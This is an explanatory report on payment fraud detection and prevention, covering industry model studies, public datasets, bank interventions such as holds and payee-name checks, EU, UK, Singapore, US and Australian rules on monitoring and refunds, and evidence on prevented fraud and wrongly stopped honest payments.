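Several payment companies have recently compared new models with the ones they were already using:

| Study | Data | Compared with | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Live Visa payments | Four Visa models, one of them in production | 8.9–14.2% better on Visa's main business measure | 1–2 ms per 1,000 payments, after the original score |
| Han and colleagues | Live payments at Ant International | Previous system based on XGBoost | 37.9% lower overall loss rate | Within 120 ms |
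| Yeh and colleagues | About 6 billion Visa payments by 30 million cardholders | Visa's deployed system | Ratio of 2.1 on Visa's measure of abnormal behaviour | Feasible in real time, according to Visa |
| *TransactionGPT* | 10 million Visa test sequences | Visa's production model | 22.5% better on a confidential measure | Within Visa's service limit |

The first two studies are the most convincing because they used live payments. Fang and colleagues fixed their add-on in advance and recorded its scores before anyone knew which payments were fraudulent, so the results could not influence the design. All four models improved with the add-on. The scores were not used to approve or decline payments, so the study doesn't show how much money the add-on would save. The researchers designed the add-on for weekly updates but left it unchanged during the test, so they have yet to show how much the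 updates help.

Ant International compared actual losses under the old and new systems, with the same number of interventions for each. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) describes a test from June to October 2026 that randomly assigned payments to the new model or one of two older ones. In the first stage of an evaluation on card payments, the new model caught 29.79% of risky transactions, compared with 7.39% for XGBoost and 16.52% for another neural network. The new model still missed about 70% of them. Han and colleagues' system entered service for small businesses the day this test began, so the two papers may partly describe the same trial and should not count as independent confirmation.

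The same research shows why payment history has limited value in some businesses. At Ant International's service for small and medium-sized merchants, 77% of the test payments had no earlier payments by the same user. Confirmed fraud is also scarce, and the wallet business had only 732 examples for training. Han and colleagues first trained their model on 24.5 million payment histories without fraud labels. After further training on only 76 of the confirmed cases, it outperformed a model trained from scratch on all 732.

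Relative figures are hard to interpret without the baseline. Ostroukhov and colleagues report that Revolut's largest model caught 64.7% more fraud than the bank's earlier one, with 16.7% higher precision. That could mean an increase from 10% to 16% of all fraud, or from 50% to 82%. Fraud rates are also often secret. Visa's researchers do not disclose their fraud rate, and HSBC's researchers removed honest payments until 43% of the test data were fraudulent, partly to hide the true rate. HSBC's sequence model beat XGBoost and LightGBM on roughly 33,000 of these test samples, but the result is of little use for estimating how many false alarms the model would cause among real payments.

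### Public datasets

Outside researchers rarely have access to real payment data, so many use the same few public datasets:

| Dataset | Payments | Fraud rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card dataset | 284,807, real | 0.17% | Covers two days in 2013, disguises most features and doesn't identify the card |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540, real | 3.50% | Has far more fraud than normal traffic, and anonymised features |
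| PaySim | 6,362,620, simulated | 0.13% | Contains fraud in only two of five payment types |

Comparing a payment with the customer's past behaviour is central to how banks detect fraud, and a model can't do this with the European card dataset. Wang's model achieved an average precision of 0.974 on that dataset, where 1 is perfect. But Wang mixed earlier and later payments in training and testing, whereas a bank has to predict future fraud from past cases. *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) reports a fraud rate for the IEEE-CIS dataset that is about 50 times the official European rate for remote card payments. A model's precision would therefore be much lower on ordinary payments.

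Simulated data have a more basic problem, because the people who write the simulator decide what fraud looks like. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) shows that all 8,213 frauds in the simulated PaySim data are transfers or cash withdrawals. A model can learn that the other three transaction types are always safe, which no real bank could assume. The data in *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) were built more carefully. They contain 1.1 million company transfers, including 42 invented fraud rings that a financial-crime investigator checked individually. Even so, the test measures only how well a model finds the kinds of fraud the researchers thought of, and most tests of vehicle monitors have the same limitation.

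On Sparkov, another simulated card dataset, the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores contained 97% of the money lost to fraud. In Ant International's wallet business, the top 0.5% contained about 25% of the fraud cases when Han and colleagues trained their model on a tenth of the labels. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of money and the second is a share of cases, but a gap this wide suggests that the simulated fraud is much easier to find. Public datasets still have an advantage over the company studies because anyone can repeat the test.

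## What can be done with a payment that looks fraudulent?

A bank that suspects fraud can refuse the payment, ask for further proof of identity, warn the customer, phone them or hold the money for a while. After a payment, it can still try to get the money back. The right choice depends largely on who is paying. A thief with stolen details and a customer following a fraudster's instructions may get the same fraud score, but measures that stop the thief often have no effect on the customer.

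| Intervention | When it acts | Fraud it can stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | At the decision | Unauthorised and authorised | The payer tries another route |
| Step-up authentication | Before the decision | Unauthorised | The payer is the real customer |
| Payee-name check | Before the customer confirms | Authorised, if the payee's name is false | The customer believes an excuse for the mismatch |
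| Tailored warning | Before the customer confirms | Authorised | The fraudster has prepared the customer for it |
| Phone call | While the payment waits | Unauthorised and authorised | The customer lies or doesn't answer |
| Temporary hold | For hours or days | Mainly authorised | The customer still believes the fraudster afterwards |
| Block on the receiving account | After the money arrives | Unauthorised and authorised | The money has already moved on |
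| Recall | After the payment | Unauthorised and authorised | Nothing is left to return |

Refusing a payment usually ends a theft, because the bank can block the card or account at the same time. But a customer who was tricked into making a payment will still believe the fraudster after the bank refuses it, and may try another bank or withdraw cash.

Money is easier to recover after a card payment than after a transfer. Card networks have a dispute procedure, called chargeback, that lets the card issuer reclaim money from the shop's bank. After a transfer, the sending bank can usually only ask the receiving bank to return what is left, and a criminal can empty an account within minutes. Blocking the receiving account may also come too late for one victim but still protect others.

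### Why a deceived customer passes the identity check

EU law requires banks to check the customer's identity for most electronic payments, and fraud monitoring often helps them decide when they can skip the check. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). For online payments, the approval is valid only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for a €40 purchase can't use it for a €4,000 transfer.

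Someone with only a stolen card number fails this check because they don't have the customer's phone. A deceived customer has all three things, so further checks would not help.

Some victims read out a security code to a caller, who then makes the payment. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of a new Payment Services Regulation that is not yet law, classes such payments as unauthorised. These victims would therefore often have stronger refund rights than victims who make the payment themselves, even if the caller told both the same story. The text also sets a default delay of four hours when someone activates a banking app remotely or raises a spending limit, which gives the customer time to notice possible fraud.

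### Does the name match the account?

Banks traditionally routed transfers by account number and ignored the name the customer typed. With a payee-name check, the sending bank asks the receiving bank whether the name and number belong together before the customer confirms the payment. The customer then learns whether they match, nearly match or don't match, and sees the correct name if they nearly match.

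Banks in the euro area have had to run this check on euro transfers since October 2025. In Portugal, the central bank's service ran it on 404 million payments in the first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The current duty covers only some firms and some types of transfer, according to Linklaters' *Payments in 2026*. The new regulation would extend the duty to all credit transfers and make the sending bank refund a payment that went wrong because a bank did not apply the check properly.

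The check works well against typing errors and invoice fraud, in which a criminal copies a real builder's bill and changes the account number. It works less well against a caller who can explain the mismatch, for instance by claiming that the "safe" account is in a security manager's name. If the caller gives the account owner's true name, the check doesn't help, and the match may even reassure the victim.

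EU rules let the customer go ahead with a payment despite a name mismatch, and under the agreed text a bank can't suspend a transfer because of the name check alone. This seems sensible, since honest customers often type nicknames or a company's trading name.

### £20,000 to a "safe" account

Suppose that on a Monday morning, a caller claiming to work for a British bank's security team tells a customer that criminals are about to empty their account. The customer must move £20,000 of savings to a new payee and tell nobody why. The two banks have different parts of the evidence (all the details are invented):

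| | Sending bank | Receiving bank |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The customer's usual phone and correct password, a new payee, most of the savings leaving, a name mismatch | A three-week-old account, five deposits from strangers since Friday, rapid withdrawals, the payer's name |
| Can't see | What the caller said, the other deposits | The customer's habits, the warnings they ignored |
| Before the payment | Warn, phone, hold or refuse | Restrict the account, share its suspicion where the law allows |
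| After the payment | Ask for the money back | Freeze and return what is left |

The sending bank might proceed as follows:

1. The app reports that the name doesn't match. The caller has told the customer to expect this, so the customer continues.
2. The app asks what the payment is for. On the caller's advice, the customer selects building work, and therefore gets a warning about fake invoices instead of one about "safe" accounts.
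3. The bank holds the payment and phones the customer. Its staff ask which builder it is, what the work involves and whether anyone has told the customer to keep the payment secret.
4. If the customer admits what happened, the bank cancels the payment. If not, it must decide whether to keep holding the money, refuse the payment or send it.

A fraudster posing as the bank's security team has just made a very similar call, so the customer has no obvious reason to trust the bank's call more. The bank can suggest that the customer hang up and dial the number on their card, preferably from another phone.

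If the receiving bank told the sending bank about the five deposits, the decision would be much easier. The agreed EU text would require banks to join arrangements for sharing such data when they have objective reasons to suspect a user of fraud. They could share account and transaction details but not the customer's behavioural profile. The text would also limit the data each bank's monitor may use. The sending bank could analyse the payer's behaviour, device and payment history, while the receiving bank would work mainly with the history of the payee's account and the payer's name.

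### How long can a bank hold the money?

In the UK, the money must normally arrive by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. Since 30 October 2024, the sending bank has been able to delay certain suspicious payments by up to 72 more hours. In the example, the bank could hold the £20,000 until the end of Friday if it established reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Tuesday.

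The bank can use its power to delay a payment only if it suspects fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs the time to contact the customer or a relevant third party, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) adds that the delay can last no longer than necessary. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay and can be liable for costs it causes.

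In *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, the barristers Evans and Patel (2024) highlight the requirement that the bank "has established" reasonable grounds. This wording probably requires specific evidence, not just a hunch. It is less clear whether a high model score would be enough if nobody at the bank could explain it.

The delay is meant to allow time to reach people who are still under a fraudster's influence. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister responsible, who wanted banks and police to be able to "break the fraudster's spell".

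The new EU regulation would go further in one respect by requiring the sending bank to suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. An unusual payment would not be a sufficient reason by itself. The bank would also have to make all reasonable efforts to contact the customer. But the Council of the European Union's text gives the bank no extra days, so it would still have to decide on an ordinary transfer by the end of the next business day.

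For an instant transfer, the sending bank would have ten seconds to decide and no duty to consult the customer first. In practice, it could only send the money or refuse. Refusing may still help, because a customer who tries again with an ordinary transfer gives the bank a day to phone them.

The receiving bank would also gain the power to return a payment that it had objective reasons to suspect, and would have to return it if those reasons were "clear and incontrovertible". For an instant transfer, it too would have only ten seconds.

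None of this applies yet. EU governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 in October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December (Executive Digest, 2026, *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro*), and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, and the wider name check after 27 months, so banks are unlikely to have to comply before autumn 2028.

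### When the customer refuses to believe it

Singapore has a stronger measure for people who keep trying to pay a scammer. The Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts and credit. To issue an order, an officer must reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for one, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025).

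A restriction order is a last resort after other attempts to convince the person have failed, according to the ministry (cited in China Daily, 2025). It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a total of about six months. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia explains that the person can ask the police for access to money for daily expenses and bills. They can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

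An order can cover accounts at several banks, unlike a hold by one bank, which is useful because a caller who fails at one bank can tell the victim to try another. The account holder also can't end the restriction just by insisting that the payment is genuine, as a well-coached victim would.

### Duties to look for fraud

A power to stop payments is of little use if a bank doesn't look for suspicious ones, so several jurisdictions also regulate monitoring itself.

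| Jurisdiction | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Both banks must monitor each transfer for fraud | Agreed, but not yet law |
| United States | Companies using the ACH network must have risk-based processes to identify fraud | In effect since March or June 2026, depending on the company |
| Australia | Businesses must prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams | Act passed in February 2025, with duties only for industries that the government designates |

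Under the EU text, the sending bank would have to monitor a payment before executing it, and the receiving bank before making the money available. If the customer's bank could not provide evidence that both had done so, it would have to refund the payment.

The US rules come from Nacha, the organisation that governs the ACH network, which carries payroll, bill payments and other bank transfers. They cover unauthorised payments and those "authorised under false pretences". The second category includes fraud by criminals posing as a supplier or an employee, but not the sale of goods that don't exist. Companies can match their monitoring to the risk and don't have to screen every payment before processing it. The rules don't require a bank to refund every fraudulent payment its monitoring missed.

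In June 2026, PYMNTS reported that a US House committee had advanced bills to give banks more flexibility in responding to payment fraud, after a dispute over whether federal standards should replace state ones (*Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills*).

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is meant to cover a wider range of businesses. The government planned to begin with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, since a scam may start with an advertisement or a text message long before any payment reaches a bank. The Act protects a business from liability for up to 28 days if it blocks suspicious activity in good faith and proportionately while it investigates. Without that protection, a receiving bank might hesitate to freeze an account that could turn out to be legitimate.

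### Who bears the loss

In general, the law protects customers much better against unauthorised fraud than against authorised fraud:

| | Unauthorised payment | Payment by a deceived customer |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The bank normally refunds it | The two banks share a refund of up to £85,000 |
| EU today | The bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day | Usually no right to a refund, unless a bank failed to apply the name check |
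| EU under the agreed text | The bank may first investigate suspected gross negligence | A full refund if the fraudster posed as the customer's own bank |
| United States | The bank bears most of a consumer's loss if the consumer reports it promptly | Usually no federal right to a refund |

In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced that, under current EU rules, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once, even if it considers the customer grossly negligent (*Payment services*, 2026). The bank can claim the money back afterwards if it proves gross negligence. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects that the customer committed fraud, and it has to report that suspicion to the authorities. The case involved a customer in Poland who entered her login details on a fake copy of her bank's website, which led to a thief transferring about €700. Her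 bank had refused a refund on the grounds of gross negligence.

The new regulation would partly reverse that outcome. A bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigated. The regulation would therefore help some scam victims but put some phishing victims in a weaker position.

The main new EU right for victims of authorised fraud would require a bank to refund a consumer only if the fraudster posed as that bank and used a channel attributed to it, such as its phone number. The consumer would have to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The Portugal Brief points out that this right would not cover people deceived by a caller posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. These victims might still avoid the loss if a bank had failed to monitor the payment, or had failed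 to suspend it despite good reasons for suspicion.

The UK rule is much broader. Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes draft SI* (2024) explains that the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 required the payments regulator to mandate refunds for authorised fraud. The resulting scheme began on 7 October 2024 and covers most scams that use domestic bank transfers, whoever the fraudster pretended to be. The sending bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days, and can recover half from the receiving bank. It can deduct up to £100, and can refuse if the customer was complicit or grossly negligent. Neither the deduction nor the negligence exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves.

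If the customer in the example lost £20,000 and the bank deducted £100, the customer would get back £19,900, and each bank would pay £9,950. A customer who lost £120,000 would get back at most £85,000. Each bank would pay £42,500, and the customer would lose the remaining £35,000.

Without such a scheme, customers can bear most of the losses. In Ireland, payment users bore about 75% of the fraud losses that payment providers recorded for 2025 (€84 million of €112.7 million), according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

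### How liability changes the threshold

The earlier rule for refusing a payment compared the expected fraud loss with the cost of a false decline. Other interventions don't always stop a fraud, so the rule needs one more quantity, s, the chance that the intervention prevents the loss when the payment is fraudulent. With p as the probability of fraud, L as the bank's loss and C as the cost of disturbing an honest customer, intervening is better than doing nothing when:

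p > C / (C + s × L)

For a customer who is paying a scammer, an identity check has an s of almost zero, so it isn't worthwhile at any realistic score. For the other interventions, the threshold depends heavily on how much of the £20,000 the bank would have to pay. Suppose that a warning costs £1 and stops 5% of scams, a hold with a phone call costs £50 and stops 50%, and a refusal costs £400 and stops 90%. (These figures are invented.)

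| Bank's loss if the scam succeeds | Warn above | Hold and phone above | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 in staff time and goodwill | 9.1% | 33% | 69% |
| £10,000, half of the payment | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| £20,000, the whole payment | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

A bank that stood to lose only £200 would phone the customer only if the chance of fraud was at least one in three. Using the same model and score, it would phone at a chance of one in a hundred if it had to bear half of the loss.

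Splitting the loss also gives the receiving bank a financial reason to close accounts that criminals use. If only the sending bank pays, the receiving bank saves little by closing these accounts, although it often has the best evidence against them. With a 50:50 split, however, each bank counts only half of the loss when setting its own threshold for acting.

Liability can also make banks too cautious. A bank that must refund every successful scam has a strong reason to hold a suspicious-looking payment, even if it is a genuine deposit on a house, but the buyer may bear most of the loss if the purchase falls through. Full reimbursement might make some customers less careful too, which is the usual argument for deducting part of the refund and for denying it in cases of gross negligence.

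Under the EU text, a bank that has good reasons to suspect fraud but lets the payment through bears the loss. By itself, that rule could give a bank an incentive to avoid finding reasons for suspicion. The monitoring duty and the requirement that the bank prove it complied reduce that incentive.

An online platform would have to compensate the bank that refunded a fraud victim if the platform knew about the content that led to the fraud and failed to remove it promptly. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the Parliament's negotiator, René Repasi, calls this liability a win. He also wanted banks to bear more of the burden "if they fail to do their part".

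### Whose money is it?

The main objection to these interventions is that the money belongs to the customer. Adults are free to lend to an unreliable friend or invest in a bad business, and a bank that questions such payments is judging the customer's choices as well as the risk of fraud. English law has traditionally favoured following the customer's instructions. In 2023, the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a customer who had been deceived into sending £700,000 abroad, and ruled that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction without questioning whether it is wise.

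Supporters of intervention can reply that a deceived customer hasn't really chosen the payment the bank is carrying out. The customer in the example wants to protect £20,000, not give it to a criminal. This is a good argument for a short hold, which gives the customer time to learn the facts and still lets them decide. It is a weaker argument for a long restriction, because the authorities may be wrong about the facts and the customer may be right.

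Singapore's orders raise this problem most sharply. *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore* (Chua, 2025) describes them as a measure for "stubborn" victims who deny the scam despite the evidence. But someone the police wrongly believe is a victim would also deny it, so the denial is poor evidence. That person must then ask the police for access to their own money, and the appeal goes to the head of the same police force. Fintech News Singapore reports a similar concern about balancing protection with financial autonomy, from someone who accepts that the need to prevent scams is compelling.

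Customers can also lose some privacy. A bank that asks what a transfer is for may learn about a medical treatment, a divorce or a political donation. If banks share suspicions, one bank's false alarm could make it harder for an honest person to use another bank. The agreed EU text addresses part of this risk by forbidding banks to close an account or turn away a customer solely because of shared information they haven't assessed themselves.

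Some protections avoid much of the conflict because customers choose them in advance. Under the EU text, customers could set their own spending limits, and the bank could not change them without the customer's agreement. Customers could shorten or switch off the four-hour delay on raising a limit, but that change would also take four hours. A caller who wanted £20,000 immediately would then face a limit the customer had set before the call.

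## Do payment interventions reduce losses, and whom do they wrongly stop?

Payment interventions have probably reduced some kinds of fraud in the UK, where the published figures are unusually detailed. Total losses are still slightly higher than in 2020 because other kinds of fraud have grown. The number of honest payments stopped by the same measures is much harder to find, because the industry's statistics don't include mistaken refusals.

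### Losses in the UK and Europe

The main UK figures come from a trade association for banks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024:

| | Losses | Change from 2024 | Cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £703.4m | −5% | 3,814,128 | £184 |
| Authorised fraud | £576.4m | +19% | 248,070 | £2,324 |

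Each card or account counts as one case, so a thief who uses two of a person's cards creates two cases. The losses include money that victims later got back, which for authorised fraud was £354.3 million, or 61% of losses.

In the European Economic Area, payment fraud rose by 17% to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to a joint report by the EBA and the ECB. Fraudulent transfers rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, and card fraud by 4% to €1.3 billion. More than half of the money in fraudulent transfers came from payers whom criminals had manipulated. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card fraud.

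Newer national figures mostly show increases. In Belgium, fraud rose by 35% to €369 million in 2025, of which transfers made up €307 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026). The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports a rise of more than a quarter in Ireland. In Austria, fraud in the first half of 2026 came to €50.8 million, 12% more than a year earlier but 27% less than in the previous six months, according to preliminary figures from the central bank, OeNB (2026).

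Rising losses don't show that interventions fail, because losses might have risen faster without them. To measure an intervention's effect, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### How much fraud did banks prevent?

UK Finance reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals attempted to steal. The calculation is:

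share prevented = prevented fraud / (prevented fraud + losses)

With losses of £703.4 million, this gives 70%. The figure excludes authorised fraud, which is the type that is growing.

The report defines losses and cases but not prevented fraud, and the definition could greatly change the prevented fraud figure. If a thief tries to buy a £500 phone ten times with a stolen card and the bank refuses every attempt, adding up the attempts gives £5,000 of prevented fraud. But if the card had only £1,000 of credit left, the thief could have taken at most £1,000. The figure may also include honest payments that the bank refused and the customer never queried.

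The amount prevented also depends heavily on how much criminals attempt. UK Finance's figures for cheques show this most clearly:

| Year | Cheque fraud prevented | Cheque fraud losses | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £550.8m | £53.6m | 91% |
| 2023 | £12.3m | £5.6m | 69% |
| 2025 | £107.4m | £4.1m | 96% |

The amount of fraud that banks prevent is a poor measure of how well they protect customers, because it can rise simply when more fraud is attempted. Banks prevented 45 times as much cheque fraud in 2019 as in 2023, but they also lost almost ten times as much. In remote banking, which covers online, phone and app banking, the amount prevented fell by 10% in 2025, even though the share of attempted fraud prevented rose from 65% to 70% and losses fell by 27%.

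A bank could get a better estimate by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse. In a hypothetical sample of 2,000 such payments, if 300 turned out to be fraudulent, about 15% of the bank's refusals would be correct. The test would measure both prevented fraud and false declines. The bank would have to pay for the 300 frauds, which may be acceptable for small card purchases. The test would be hard to justify for scams, because the bank would be knowingly letting some customers send their savings to criminals.

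A claim to have prevented a loss is easier to believe when the customer was about to hand over the money. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. UK Finance describes two vulnerable customers who had paid roofers £16,000 and returned to the bank because the roofers wanted £15,000 more. The roofers were waiting outside in a van, and the police arrested them. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented losses of £58.8 million, about £4,900 per call. Some of these customers might have changed their minds without the police, and others may have paid later by another route.

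### Does strong authentication work?

Strong customer authentication is the two-part identity check required in the EU. Card payments that used it had lower fraud rates than those that didn't, but transfers that used it had higher rates. The EBA and the ECB think this is probably because banks apply the check to riskier or larger transfers.

A simple example shows how an effective check can look harmful. Suppose a bank has a million low-risk transfers, of which 10 are fraudulent, and a million high-risk ones, of which 200 would be fraudulent without a check. It checks only the high-risk group and stops half of the fraud there. The checked transfers then contain 100 frauds and the unchecked ones 10, so the fraud rate is ten times as high with the check, even though the check prevented 100 frauds. (All the numbers are invented.)

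The same problem affects the favourable result for cards. Card fraud is much more common when the other party is outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication check may not be required, but purchases from shops there may be riskier anyway. ECB (2025) concludes that authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, and that preventing the manipulation of payers requires other measures. That seems fair, but the comparison can't show how much fraud the check prevents.

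Payment interventions seem to have partly worked against card fraud in the UK. The average loss per case of remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details online or by phone, fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance attributes the fall to stronger authentication and one-time passcodes. But the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, and total losses hardly changed. Criminals now often trick customers into revealing the passcode. Card spending also grew over the period, and losses from all card fraud fell by about a third as a share of spending.

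The UK standards body Open Banking (2026) reports less fraud when customers approve open banking payments in their bank's app than in a browser, though fraud in the app is growing faster. App users may differ from browser users in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how secure the app is.

### Payee-name checks and warnings

If name checks and warnings work, they should mainly reduce scams in which the money goes to someone other than the person the customer meant to pay. UK Finance calls these "malicious redirection", a category that includes fake invoices and callers who pose as the police or a bank. In a "malicious payee" scam, the customer pays the intended recipient, who is a fraudster, so a name check detects no mismatch.

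| Type of scam | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £284.2m | £139.3m | −51% |
| Malicious payee | £298.8m | £437.2m | +46% |

Police and bank impersonation cases fell the most, by 80%, from 29,406 to 6,016. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment likely caused the fall.

However, the second group of scams is a poor control for the first. If name checks push criminals from fake invoices to fake investments, losses fall in the first group and rise in the second, and the gap between them exaggerates the benefit. Banks also improved their monitoring over these years, so the fall can't be credited to a single measure.

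Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. PYMNTS's *Fast Money Needs Faster Fraud Checks* (2026), based on a survey of 150 US executives, reports that 21% of firms that verify account ownership in real time catch fraud before the money moves, compared with 10% of other firms. These figures are the executives' own assessments, and firms that verify ownership in real time probably also have other good fraud tools, which could explain some of the difference.

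A randomised trial would separate the effect of a warning from everything else. The bank would show the warning to a random half of customers making similar payments and compare later losses. Because scams are rare, the trial would have to be large. The approximate number of payments needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the scam rates without and with the warning, and 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial would need about 1.1 million payments in each group to detect a fall from 20 to 15 scams per 100,000 payments. If the bank tested the warning only on suspicious payments, and it cut the scam rate from 2% to 1.5%, 11,000 payments per group would be enough, and a large bank could run either trial.

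The bank would also have to follow the customers for some time after the warning, because otherwise someone who cancels a transfer and then sends the same money through another bank would count as a success. Laboratory studies don't need such large numbers, but their participants have not spent an hour on the phone with a fraudster, so a warning may work better on them than on real victims.

### Refunds and fraud in the UK

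In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to refund most victims of authorised fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, compared the following year with 2023 and found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. The comparison adjusted for the yearly summer peak in scams and used data from 19 payment companies that handle 95% of the UK's main type of instant transfer.

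The rule applied to every company at the same time, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics instead looked at whether fraud fell most where the rule changed incentives most:

| Fraud rate before the rule | Change in scam money received | Change in scam money sent |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies with the highest rates | Fell by 52–94% | Fell by 43–88% |
| Five companies with the lowest rates | Fell by up to 23%, or not at all | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

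This is good evidence, but some of the difference would probably have appeared without the rule. A company with an unusually bad year tends to do better in the next one, and companies with weak controls had the most room to improve. The interviews provide some evidence that the rule itself contributed. One company that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in new models, payment holds and warnings. It said its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast, though the forecast may have been too pessimistic.

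Frontier Economics concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The PSR, the regulator that introduced the rule, attributed the whole £73 million fall to it.

Much of the difference between the evaluation and UK Finance's figures, which show authorised fraud rising by 19% in 2025, comes from how they date scams. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams take up to 18 months on average to be reported, so many of those in the 2025 figures probably began before the rule. This delay also means it is too early to tell from the evaluation whether the rule reduced investment scams.

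Differences in dates may not explain the whole gap between the two datasets. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, roughly level rather than a fifth lower. Part of the remaining gap arises because UK Finance includes international payments and business customers. Frontier Economics found the two datasets broadly consistent once it counted claims by the same date and left out investment scams.

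Fraud may have moved to international payments, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on scam payments sent abroad rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule, and the evaluation's main figures already include many of these payments.

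Frontier Economics estimates that companies spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule had caused the entire £39 million rise in international scams, the reduction in fraud would be only £34 million, less than the cost. That assumption is extreme, since such scams are growing in many countries. The benefit could also be larger than estimated, because fraud might have grown without the rule, and including scams that victims report late could raise the annual reduction to £91 million.

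Refunds also move losses from customers to banks. The share of scam losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. PSR (2026) reports a rate of 88% for the first 18 months, but that excludes claims that banks considered ineligible. Refund rates still range from 21% to 94% across banks, although differences in record-keeping explain some of this variation.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds have made customers careless. Companies rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of the money claimed. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, and it couldn't have made the others less careful. Customers could still become less careful if awareness grows.

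### Honest payments

Frontier Economics found that the new controls seem to have increased friction in some cases, although UK Finance says that banks have added hurdles for criminals "without creating friction for consumers". Frontier saw limited evidence of serious wider harm. Use of instant transfers kept growing. One open banking provider reported that extra approval screens may cause some customers to abandon payments, but its overall completion rate was broadly stable.

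Growth in payments is a weak test of wrongful refusals. A customer whose house deposit is held for three days will probably keep using instant transfers for everything else, so total payments can still grow despite the harm to that customer.

The published fraud figures are compatible with either a very large or a fairly modest number of honest payments being stopped. UK banks prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025. If the fraudulent payments they blocked had the same average value as a successful card fraud case, £158, there were about 8.4 million of them. If banks stopped one honest payment for each fraudulent one, they also stopped about 8.4 million honest payments. If they stopped 12, as in the earlier example of a million payments, the total was about 100 million. The average value of the blocked payments and both ratios are assumptions.

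Executives seem to regard their own procedures as a major cause of false declines or delays. In the PYMNTS survey, 71% named slow manual reviews as a leading cause, and 69% named overly cautious rules. These figures reflect managers' opinions and don't measure how often legitimate payments fail.

A frozen account can do more damage than a refused payment because the customer may be unable to pay rent or buy food. UK Finance reports that, according to its members' data, 12,438 "money mules" (people whose accounts move stolen money) were disrupted in 2025. The figure doesn't show how many were innocent. For example, someone who sells a car to a stranger may look like a mule if the buyer pays with stolen money, because the seller receives a large payment from an unknown account.

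The refund rule probably increased the risk of wrongly stopping honest recipients. It made receiving banks liable for half of each refund, and several strengthened their checks on incoming money. The benefit appears in the data as a fall in fraud, but the harm to honest recipients does not appear there because they have no refund claim to count.

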